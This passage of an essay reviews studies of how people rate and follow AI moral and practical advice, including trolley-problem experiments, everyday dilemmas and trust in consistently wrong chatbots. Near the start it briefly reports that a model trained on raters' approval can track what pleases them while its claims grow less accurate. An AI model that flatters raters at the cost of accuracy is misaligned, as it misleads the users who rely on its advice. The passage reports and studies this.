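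Moral claims can be passed on without anyone in the chain having witnessed anything, so a model might pass on the conclusion of a good argument, but it would have to do so consistently. In December 2022, researchers asked ChatGPT about sacrificing one person to save five, varying only the wording, and it sometimes advised for and sometimes against. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that the advice affected people's judgements anyway. Whichever answer is right, nobody could have learned it from a source that would have said the opposite if asked in slightly different words. Later versions of ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side. Training on people's ratings adds another risk. Reynolds observes that a model can track what raters approve of very accurately while its claims become less accurate.

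### How people rate and follow a model's advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested something close to pure testimony about morality. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read a piece of advice from December 2022. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and removed the supporting argument for some participants. The table shows how many then judged it right to push the stranger.

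| Named source | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but neither its source nor the argument had a statistically significant one. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority but found the same advice more plausible. Krügel and his colleagues suspect that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and justify their choice afterwards.

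In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied advice about everyday moral conflicts, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to one's uncle for $200 when a buyer online would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed to either the model or a philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The named source made no significant difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

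In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either useful or ridiculous answers. The ridiculous one recommended daily interpretive dance to a user who asked about lazy teammates. People rated it far lower, but its later, sensible advice about the laptop or a used car influenced them no less than the same advice from the useful one.

In the third study, which bears most directly on deference, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did. A bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the chatbot's choice, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and his colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

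Their conclusion may be too strong, because the good reasons were fairly obvious. Anyone who reads that the online buyer offers $100 more already knows the main reason to sell to him. Reasons people had not thought of might have persuaded them further. But the bare recommendation did change people's answers, so Eleanor's way of forming a moral belief seems less peculiar in practice than it sounds in a philosophy paper.

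People are more suspicious when researchers ask them directly about AI advisers. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, particularly when the artificial ones gave utilitarian advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found that this wariness weakens when people see the advice. They took 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" and compared the columnist's replies with GPT-4's. In a pilot study without source labels, people chose GPT-4's reply as the more useful 57 per cent of the time. In the main study of 642 participants, 72.6 per cent preferred a human expert to an AI before seeing any advice. Among those who saw both replies, 53.2 per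 cent preferred the human's when the sources were shown, and 46.3 per cent when they were hidden.

Part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may be because the question changed. The researchers asked the first group whom they would like advice from, and the other groups which reply was more useful. The studies measured whether people found the replies useful, and a reply can be useful to read without being right. It can also be useful without agreeing with the reader. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that people facing dilemmas preferred an AI adviser that argued from their values but recommended a different choice from the one those values favoured.

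There is less evidence about taste and beauty, and some of it predates chatbots. In experiments in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020), people more often took an AI's recommendation when choosing a product for its practical qualities, and a human's when choosing for pleasure. *Would You Trust an AI Chef?* found that people trusted AI recipes as much as traditional ones for standard dishes but less for innovative ones. This seems sensible, since cooks have probably tried many recipes like a standard one but may have tried none like an innovative one.

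A cook also finds out at dinner whether the recipe was any good. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this kind of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave people reasoning questions with definite answers and had them discuss five with a chatbot, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent. Someone who takes a chatbot's word about a promise to an uncle is usually like the people without feedback, because nobody will tell him afterwards whether it was right.
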